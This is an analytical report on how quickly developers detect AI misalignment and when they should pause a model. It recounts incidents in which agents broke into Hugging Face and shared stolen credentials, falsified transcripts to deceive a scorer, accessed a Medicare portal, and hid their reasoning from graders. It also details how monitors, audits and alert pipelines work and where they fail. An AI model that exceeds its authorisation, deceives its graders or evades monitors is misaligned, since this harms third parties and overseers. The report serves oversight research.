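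By then, it was too late for a pause to protect Hugging Face. Agents obtained the first secrets from its systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and shared credentials on the message board 26 minutes later. Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials, but it couldn't undo the copying of its source code, which began about 44 hours after the first breach. OpenAI therefore had less than two days to notice and stop the attack before the copying began, but the alert that led to a stop came more than eight days into the attack. If OpenAI had stopped the agents in late May or on 27 June and kept them stopped until it understood the message board, it could have prevented the attack.

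This account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, relies on the company's own reports. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the days around the attack. METR did not examine the events of May or OpenAI's internal investigation. The company's reports are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes them somewhat more credible, but no outsider has confirmed the dates of the missed warnings.

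### Four incidents with fewer published dates

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on the day in August, the company took between 44 and 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to report it. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, since OpenAI already knew of the access during the second.

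Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside systems during tests dating back to April, so the earliest breach was at least 91 days old. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests. OpenAI had announced its own incident nine days earlier, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its records. In September, Google confirmed an incident during a test in May, three to five months earlier.

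The shortest delay between an incident and its disclosure in 2026 was at OpenAI, whose research model escaped on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the training run and had published an account by 25 September. Without the time of the first alert, it is unclear how much of those five days detection took.

### What the delays have in common

The next table turns the dates into delays. Ranges appear where only the month is known.

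| Incident | From act to developer's knowledge | From knowledge to disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | 2 days | 5 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 9 days |
| Medicare portal access | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | 84 days |
| Anthropic's earliest test breach | Not published | Not published | 91–120 days |
| Google's test incident | Not published | Not published | 93–152 days |
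| OpenAI training run | Not published | Not published | At most 5 days |

Outsiders clearly noticed the problem first in only one of the six cases, the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI's staff had seen earlier misbehaviour by its agents. With GPT-4o, users and staff noticed at about the same time. The accounts of the other four cases do not establish who first reported the problem, so it is unclear how often outsiders notice first.

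The Hugging Face case provides the best evidence on unread logs. After the incident, OpenAI reconstructed many of the agents' actions to the minute. The agents had also written out their reasoning, sometimes very frankly, but no system was checking it during the July tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent observing that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI later found in its training records that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

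OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI was judging its own system in hindsight. For its review, it tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, and it does not say how much that tuning affected the estimate.

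Delays seem to have been shorter where systems were being monitored. Staff were following GPT-4o's launch closely and recognised the problem within three days. Hugging Face, which had live monitoring, took at most two and a half days. By late August OpenAI required reasoning monitors for all training of its most capable models that involved tools, and it disclosed the September incident within five days. In the July tests, which had no such monitors, more than eight days passed between the first breach of Hugging Face and the alert that led to a stop. But there are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways. For example, flattery is easy to see, and a break-in sets off alarms that subtler misbehaviour would not.

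The alert of 27 June came within a day of the agents taking control of the server, but the people who read it decided to let the test continue. More monitoring would not have been enough, because they also needed a rule for responding to alerts. OpenAI has since introduced one for the most severe alerts, under which responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

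### Were these failures of containment?

A sceptic could argue that several of these incidents are weak evidence about misalignment. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for its hacking test, and the environment meant to contain the agents had undiscovered weaknesses. The test also put unusual pressure on the agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. On this view, developers should improve security and tests, because pausing a model would address the wrong problem.

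The argument is a good reason not to use these incidents to estimate how often a model misbehaves in public use. It may also apply to some of Anthropic's cases. If a misconfigured test presented a real organisation's system as a legitimate target, a model that attacked it would have been following instructions, and the incident would be closer to ordinary error.

This objection is less convincing for the attack on Hugging Face. A weakness in the environment explains how the agents could get out, but they also chose to attack a company unrelated to their task. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and went ahead. Others found the same message board, recognised the same problem and declined to take part, so the environment did not determine the outcome. The objection also does not apply to GPT-4o, which was in normal public use and had no containment to escape.

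Whether the cause was the model's aims or a badly configured server matters less for detection time than it might seem. A developer has to notice that an agent is somewhere it should not be before anyone can determine how it got there. In July, noticing this depended on OpenAI's logs, alerts and on-call staff, as it would have with either cause.

### Incidents missing from the record

These six cases make detection look faster than it is, because they exclude incidents that nobody has detected yet. Suppose half of all incidents take 10 days to detect, the other half take 300, and incidents have occurred at a steady rate for 180 days. A list of known cases would include nearly all the 10-day incidents and none of the 300-day ones, so the average delay would appear to be 10 days when it is actually 155.

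Publicity creates a second bias, which can work in the other direction. A developer that catches an agent within minutes and stops it may have nothing newsworthy to report, so delays in the known cases may be longer than usual. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Researchers could then calculate delays for minor incidents as well as serious ones. Four of the six cases here involve OpenAI, but this could reflect how much the company has disclosed as well as how often its models misbehave. METR's investigators acknowledge that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

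The most important gap concerns deliberate concealment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did try to deceive the test's scorer. They wrongly believed it would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they worked out how to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents made little effort to hide from OpenAI's staff. They discussed the attack openly in their reasoning, left tens of thousands of messages on a company server and, in an earlier wave of activity, generated enough traffic to crash it. Even so, ten weeks passed between the first attempted break-in and the stop.

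In a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning and kept its traffic low might have avoided both the June alert and the July crash. The six cases don't show how long such a model would go unnoticed.

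## The testing and monitoring needed to detect misalignment in time

Developers look for misalignment by testing a model before they use it and monitoring it afterwards. Both produce far more material than people can read, so how quickly they detect misalignment depends a good deal on how they divide the reading between their staff and other AI models.

### Evaluations and audits before use

In a behavioural evaluation, testers put the model in a prepared situation, such as a coding task that it can complete only by cheating, and a person or another model grades the response. Testers can run the same situations on every new version and compare how often each one misbehaves. But they can only write tests for faults they have thought of.

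Alignment auditors search for unwanted aims by whatever means they have, without a particular fault in mind, so it is hard to know how much a clean result is worth. To measure that, researchers need a model with a known fault that they can hide from the auditors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model at Anthropic in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. As they explain in a post with the same title, they first taught the model about errors made by reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

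Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Three found the objective by provoking the model, searching its training data and using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The fourth, which had no access to the training data or the model's weights, failed. Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal, and outside auditors usually have the least access.

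Skilled auditors are scarce, so developers have begun to automate the work. An auditing agent is an AI model with tools for questioning another model and, in some versions, for examining its training data or internal activity. It forms a guess about what is wrong and investigates it over many turns. When Anthropic used such an agent to audit the same model later in 2025, the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of individual investigations. Combining the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

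At these rates, a positive finding is more useful than a clean one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a fault of this kind, and that the agent never reports a fault that isn't there. One clean investigation lowers the probability only to about 47%, and a clean combined result lowers it to about 37%. A developer that treated either result as clearance to deploy would take a large risk.

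By 2026 Anthropic was using automated audits on a much larger scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, describes tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. Staff also used an earlier model to screen several hundred thousand transcripts from training. They found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and successful attempts in about 0.01%. A reviewer reading a few hundred episodes would probably not have seen any.

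The audit also shows why an average can mislead. Anthropic found Mythos Preview better aligned than its predecessors on nearly every measure, with less than half as much deceptive behaviour as Claude Opus 4.6. But when outside testers gave the model a transcript in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. The sabotage result may matter more for a decision about pausing, because a long-running agent that makes one bad choice will then have that choice in its own transcript, as in the test.

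### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness weakens all of these methods. Researchers can measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. They can also check the model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test, which may appear even when the written reasoning doesn't mention one.

Training can worsen evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety risks, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports from the two organisations' joint work that models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. This could help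 explain the rise in evaluation awareness, since a model rewarded for satisfying a grader may learn to notice when one is present.

In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic later found signs in Mythos Preview's internals that the model was privately considering whether it was in a test. It is unclear whether this is an increase from 20.6%, because the models, tests and methods differ, and Anthropic had not applied the new method to its earlier models. Anthropic considered the rate low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations.

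Whether that confidence is justified depends on which tests make up the 29% that the model suspects. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If its suspicions are unrelated to the temptation in each scenario, the tests still capture 71% of the misbehaviour, and the developer can correct for the rest by multiplying the measured rate by 1.4. But the model may be most suspicious of the scenarios that offer the strongest temptation, since these are often the most contrived. The tests could then miss nearly all the misbehaviour, even with the average rate of awareness still at 29%.

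Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, for example by replaying real tasks, or by interfering with the model's ability to recognise a test. In one version of its automated audit, Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. If misbehaviour rises when this awareness is suppressed, the ordinary tests understated it. If it doesn't rise, the result is only partly reassuring, because researchers can suppress only the forms of awareness they have learned to locate.

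The same internal methods revealed more worrying behavior during training. In a small number of episodes, the model reasoned about how a grader would score its work without writing this down, and in one it reasoned about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. Anthropic found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and a few episodes do not amount to a strategy. However, the episodes show that tests relying on written reasoning can miss the signs of misalignment they are meant to detect.

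### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before allowing widespread internal use. This was the first time it had set aside such a period. Previously, it let staff use a new version as soon as the checks made during training looked satisfactory, even in coding tools that allow a model to act with little supervision.

During the 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model, and the company kept it out of its agentic tools. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They ran the automated audit with and without suppressed awareness, looked for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or important cryptographic keys. The team combined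 the results into one recommendation for research leaders. The leaders approved internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

The review found no coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. The review also found that this early version was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. The review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only in monitored internal use. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents there, nearly all involving earlier versions, and changed the model's training several times in response.

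Anthropic's explanation is partly that the behaviour was rare. Its monitoring of internal use found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest acts by earlier versions in less than 0.0002%. At those upper limits, testers would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the first kind of behaviour and about 1.5 million for the second. The automated auditor also had trouble simulating very long tasks convincingly, and the small testing group could not match the variety of work that staff later gave the model. More hours of testing alone would not have fixed this, because a week of short, artificial tasks could have missed the same faults.

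A day of testing is therefore best suited to catching blatant faults. It gave Anthropic a chance to stop a model that would readily steal its own weights, and the company plans to repeat the testing. But the evidence that led to changes in the model came from monitoring how staff used it.

### Monitoring a model in use

Monitoring starts with logs. A useful log records which version of the model was running, its instructions and permissions, every tool call and its result, and any written reasoning. Investigators need the version to know which model to pause, and they may need the permissions to tell a misaligned act from an authorised one.

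The fastest automated checks examine each command before it runs, block forbidden ones and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. They can prevent harm outright, but they work less well for agents that run for hours or days, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result no one would have approved. OpenAI found this with its long-running model. Developers therefore add monitors that assess the whole sequence of actions and where it is heading. These assessments come later, and each takes more computing power because the monitor must reread a growing record.

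OpenAI tested its new sequence monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned acts, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gave no detection rate, and the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour in the replay. The situations also all came from faults that someone had already found, so the test cannot show how well the monitor recognises new kinds of fault.

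Chain-of-thought monitoring examines the model's written reasoning. It can detect misalignment before the first misaligned act, because a model may write down a plan before carrying it out. It also helps distinguish mistakes from intentional acts.

These advantages may not last. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw much stronger reasoning within a single internal step, before the model writes anything, and noted that this makes unwritten strategic thinking more plausible. When its researchers examined cases of unwanted behaviour, they regularly found internal activity associated with breaking rules or concealment, even where the written reasoning gave no clear sign of it. A monitor that reads internal activity may therefore recover some of the information that no longer appears in the text. Building one requires access to the model's internals,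 which usually only the developer has.

OpenAI combined several of these methods when it expanded its monitoring in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The system covers both training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the system to all of Astra's work with tools. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

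There must also be a monitor that can suspend the session or a person on call who can stop the model. For the August system, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The decision to stop should therefore come within about an hour of the first sign. In July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first action. The new targets can be met only if someone is free to look at the alert when it arrives.

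### How many reviewers it takes

In the earlier example, a public service has a million sessions a day, of which 10 are misaligned. If the monitor now examines every session, flags half of the misaligned ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it produces 5 correct alerts and about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 1 alert in 200 is correct.

If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alert, reviewing the 1,005 daily alerts takes about 250 hours. That requires 31 people a day on eight-hour shifts, or about 44 employees to cover weekends as well. Because alerts arrive at all hours, 10 or 11 reviewers must be on duty at any time.

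If the review team is too small, alerts queue up and detection takes longer. Ten reviewers can clear 320 alerts a day, so the backlog grows by 685 daily. After a week it reaches about 4,800, and a real alert that joins the end of the queue waits 15 days for someone to read it, even though the monitor flagged the act on time. Reviewers also get used to false alarms, and after 200 in a row it takes discipline to examine the next alert properly.

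The simplest way to reduce the workload is to review fewer sessions. Reviewing one session in ten produces about 100 false alarms a day, which three people can handle, but it raises the expected number of misaligned acts up to the first correct flag from 2 to 20. A better monitor would help more, because cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would also reduce the work to what about three people can handle, without losing any real alerts.

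A second automated stage is meant to do this by having an AI investigator examine each alert before a person does. Suppose the investigator dismisses 95% of false alarms and passes on 80% of real ones.

| Each day | Monitor alone | With an automated second stage |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms reaching staff | 1,000 | 50 |
| Real alerts reaching staff | 5 | 4 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.5% | 7% |
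| Reviewing time | 251 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | 31 | 2 |
| Overall recall | 0.5 | 0.4 |

On these assumptions, the second stage removes the need for 29 reviewers but misses one more real alert a day. That is well worth it for a fault that recurs ten times a day, because another instance will soon follow. It is less worthwhile for a fault that does irreversible harm the first time, because the chance of catching that single act falls from 50% to 40%.

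The main concern is the assumed 80%. The second stage reviews only what the first stage flags, so it cannot catch the 5 misaligned sessions that the monitor missed. It may also make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both rely on similar models. An investigator might accept the agent's innocent explanation for its actions, or lack the context to recognize that a routine-looking command was forbidden. Anthropic recorded fewer than ten cases in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview tried to manipulate an AI judge that had repeatedly rejected its work. The company thought the manipulation very unlikely to fool most models, but a second stage has to withstand more convincing attempts.

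The outside team that examined the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI investigators. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), team member Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the AI investigators' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Summarising a sprawling attack is harder than sorting one alert, so this criticism can't be used to estimate recall, but it is a reason not to let an automated stage close cases without any human check.

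A developer can check the second stage by having people read a random sample of the alerts it dismisses. In the example, it dismisses 951 alerts a day, one of them real. Reading 50 a day takes another 12.5 hours and has about a 5% chance of finding the real one, so the first mistake takes 19 days to find on average. That is too slow to catch an urgent case, but quick enough to reveal that the second stage has a blind spot. Planting known examples of misbehaviour among the alerts would measure the second stage's recall much faster, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers know.

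The review workload is another reason to expand deployment in steps. At the same false-alarm rate, 2,000 internal sessions a day produce two false alarms, which take half an hour to review. At 20,000 sessions, the review takes five hours, which one person can still manage. Up to about that scale, a developer can examine every session and have a person read every alert. As sessions increase further, the developer increasingly has to trust one AI system's judgement of another.

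### What outside evaluators were promised and given

So far, the developer has done all the testing, monitoring and reviewing. Outsiders need access to check whether it did so properly, and in 2026 the largest AI companies promised extensive access. In September Amodei proposed that every leading developer host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. According to The Indian Express, they would have desks, badges, laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams. They would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. Altman pledged to match this with "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

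Partial access has already let outside reviewers read a company's evidence and publicly disagree with the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because the staff survey behind it was too small and too coarse. But METR was mostly judging material that the companies had prepared, and a company's report cannot reveal a problem that the company has missed.

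Anthropic came closer to keeping the September promise. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

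Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will also evaluate the company's models, but the concern there is Accenture's business ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

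OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months to examine whether models try to subvert oversight and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the access includes model versions from different points in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

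These projects are useful, but they are not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access and will publish its requests, but OpenAI decides whether to grant them. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before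 any substantive conversation.

| | September promise | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Mostly comparable to internal risk teams | Roughly that of internal risk teams, with stated exceptions | Selected models, data and documents for each project |
| Task | Check safety practices, report incidents, assess models and training | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Assess tests, safeguards, model internals and one large training run |
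| Publication | Reports on incidents and on compliance | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Redactions on request; for Transluce, nothing on internal-only models |

The most important difference for pauses is what the assessors are asked to do. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor who reads internal messages and talks to the on-call staff would have a good chance of finding a decision like the one in June to let OpenAI's hacking test continue after an alert, but one who studies only models and training data could miss it.

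OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved group. Companies also have legitimate reasons for caution, since the details that reveal a model's risks can be the ones a competitor would want, and each additional person with access could leak them. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, calls Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back. OpenAI had dismissed him shortly before, so he is hardly neutral, but Transluce's description of its own terms supports his factual claims. Secrecy about architecture is easier to defend than limits on conversations with staff, because an evaluator can establish that staff ignored an alert without knowing how the model works.

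Outside investigators can do little with access unless they have time to use it. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, notes that the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. At eight hours a day, that gave them at most 144 hours between them. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would have taken almost 1,200 hours, about eight times as long. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they knew was worse than their own.

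Government institutes have their own expertise, but companies choose how much access to give them. In 2024 the US and UK institutes ran their first joint pre-release test of a model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they tested for capability and misuse, examining the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development and trying to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, under which the US center had early access to an agent product and found two security weaknesses in it. By April 2026 the outside testing of Mythos Preview, in which government organisations took part, included loss of control, which is much closer to misalignment. But testing a model before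 release doesn't show an institute how the model behaves in use, where Anthropic found the worst faults.

### The minimum a regulator would need

A public authority can always act on what a company discloses or a victim reports, but then it learns of the problem only when they come forward, and only as much as they choose to tell. To order a pause based on its own evidence, it would need at least the following.

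1. **The model that is actually running.** The regulator has to test the exact version in use, including versions that only the developer's staff use, with tests that the developer has not seen. In difficult cases it also needs the weights and training data, which the unsuccessful team in Anthropic's audit experiment lacked.

2. **Logs that the developer has not selected.** The regulator must be able to draw its own sample, and the developer must keep records long enough. OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn that its model had entered the Medicare portal, so a log deleted after 30 days would already have been gone.

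3. **The alerts, including the dismissed ones.** A list of confirmed incidents cannot reveal an alert that staff wrongly set aside. The regulator also needs to know the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, preferably from test cases it has planted itself, because a month without alerts means little if the monitor misses most misaligned acts.

4. **Private contact with staff.** Employees know which warnings their managers overruled and which systems nobody monitors. They are unlikely to be frank if the company has to approve each conversation, or hears about it first.

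5. **People and computing power already in place.** At one minute per item, ten people would need about 15 working days to read the message board from the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days. A regulator that starts hiring after the alarm will be too late. A standing team can use AI investigators to go faster, provided that it has measured their mistakes beforehand.

6. **Independence from the developer.** Anthropic itself says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The same should apply to the regulator's staff and contractors, and to other business with the developer. The regulator must also be able to act on confidential evidence that it cannot publish. Otherwise a developer could delay a pause simply by disputing what the public may read.

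## How much evidence should trigger a pause

Even developers with full access to the evidence rarely have proof that a model is misaligned. They must weigh signs of varying strength, most of which have a plausible harmless explanation, against the disruption of stopping a model that people use.

### Four grades of evidence

A single odd act is the weakest evidence for a pause. In August 2026 Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a security test, and KTVU reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let the model reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* similarly attributes breaches by Anthropic's models to accidental internet access. If the test environment was at fault, the act is weaker evidence about the model. A developer can check by correcting the set-up and repeating the task, although a few hundred runs without incident cannot rule out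 a rare fault in the model.

A repeated pattern is harder to explain away than a single incident, because neither chance nor one badly configured server is likely to produce the same kind of act across many different tasks. The developer can still call the pattern a side effect of training, and may well be right, since a model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to push past obstacles, including a missing permission, without having any further aim. But this only partly excuses the behavior, because a user whose files an agent deletes without permission loses them whatever the cause.

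The evidence is stronger if the model's reasoning also states an intent, such as a plan to break a rule or hide an action. The developer can still argue that the model was imitating one of the many stories about scheming machines in its training data, or that it had recognised a test and was responding as the test seemed to expect. Researchers can remove anything that might have prompted the plan, such as a melodramatic line in the instructions, and see whether it still appears.

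The evidence is strongest when researchers trace the behaviour to a cause inside the model and show that suppressing that cause stops the behaviour. The developer can then hardly deny the fault, but can argue that it is narrow and that engineers can fix it now that they know the cause. That argument supports a short pause more than continued deployment. The developer might also question how researchers interpret the model's internal activity, since activity they associate with concealment could also appear when a model merely reads about concealment.

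These grades measure how much a finding reveals about the model, not how much damage it did. According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases provide for stronger responses to more severe incidents. Thezvi would also count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard blocked it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. A blocked attempt is nearly as strong evidence about the model as a successful one, so a developer who counts only damage will discard some of the best warnings.

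To use a finding in a decision, the developer has to turn it into a probability. Suppose 1 in 1,000 new models has a fault that will lead to serious harm. The table lists an assumed value for how many times more likely each finding is in a model with such a fault than in one without it. The developer multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 999 by that number to get the new odds, then converts those into the probability of a serious fault.

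| Finding | Times likelier with a serious fault | Probability of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| One odd act | 5 | 0.5% |
| Repeated pattern | 20 | 2% |
| Pattern with stated intent | 100 | 9% |
| Cause traced inside the model | 1,000 | 50% |

The multipliers are illustrative, and they are not higher because the behavior could have innocent explanations. The starting probability matters just as much. If 1 new model in 100 had such a fault, a single odd act would raise the probability that a model has it to about 5%.

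### The decision rule

On a simple comparison of costs, a developer should pause when

q·e·H > C

Here q is the probability that the finding signals serious harm, e is the share of that harm a pause would prevent, H is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is the loss the pause itself causes. The left side is the loss a pause prevents on average.

A product that earns $26 billion a year earns $1 billion in two weeks, so let C be $1 billion. Let H be $100 billion, somewhat less than the damage Amodei feared from a botnet. If a pause would avert all of the harm (e = 1), the developer should pause once q exceeds 1%. By the table's figures, a repeated pattern meets that threshold but one odd act does not. If a pause would avert only a fifth of the harm (e = 0.2), the threshold rises to 5%, and the developer needs a pattern with stated intent to justify pausing.

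The value of e depends largely on timing. OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July, after the agents had copied Hugging Face's code, so e was zero for that part of the damage.

Lost revenue is only a rough measure of C. A developer that rolls back to an earlier version and keeps 90% of its revenue loses $100 million in two weeks, which lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.1%, as long as the earlier version does not share the fault. C is higher if customers leave for good or if people depend on the product for urgent work. Not pausing can also hurt the developer. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without its August pause.

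The developer bears most of C, while other people may suffer most of H. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage would, considering only its own losses, wait until q reached 10%. It would then keep running a model with a pattern of misbehaviour and stated intent, even though pausing at 1% would be better for everyone overall.

### What the rule leaves out

Some losses, such as human extinction, have no sensible price, so any value of H would be arbitrary. If H were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the threshold would fall to 0.001%. The table starts from a probability of 0.1% before anyone has found anything, which is a hundred times higher. The rule would therefore forbid the use of every new model, whatever the evidence, which would support a general moratorium instead of a pause in response to a finding. One alternative is to set fixed limits,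 for example that any attempt by a model to steal its own weights leads to a stop, whatever the cost.

The rule also doesn't account for the effects of earlier pauses. A developer who always pauses at a q of 1% will be wrong 99 times for every time it is right. A hundred two-week pauses add up to nearly four years without the product. Under the rule, the developer breaks even, because the 100 pauses cost $100 billion and avert one loss of the same size. But customers would leave long before the hundredth pause, and staff would respond more slowly to each new alarm, which would reduce e. Fewer false alarms from monitoring would help, and so would cheaper pauses.

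A third omission is the option of investigating before deciding. This saves the cost of the pause if the finding turns out to be harmless, which has a probability of 1 − q. If the finding is serious, the delay forfeits some share d of the total harm that an immediate pause would have averted. Assuming that the investigation costs little and gives a clear answer, it is better to investigate first when

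(1 − q)·C > q·d·H

With the same C and H, a developer who has found a repeated pattern (q = 2%) should investigate before pausing unless the delay would forfeit more than 49% of H. This limit falls to about 10% for a pattern with stated intent (q = 9%) and to 1% for a traced cause (q = 50%). A developer should therefore investigate first when the evidence is weak and the harm is slow, and pause immediately when the evidence is strong and the harm is fast.

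Developers can also stop something small, such as a single training run, while they investigate, which is far less disruptive than withdrawing a product. In the training-run incident of 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then extended the stop to other training, tests and tool use by its most powerful models.

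### What companies have promised

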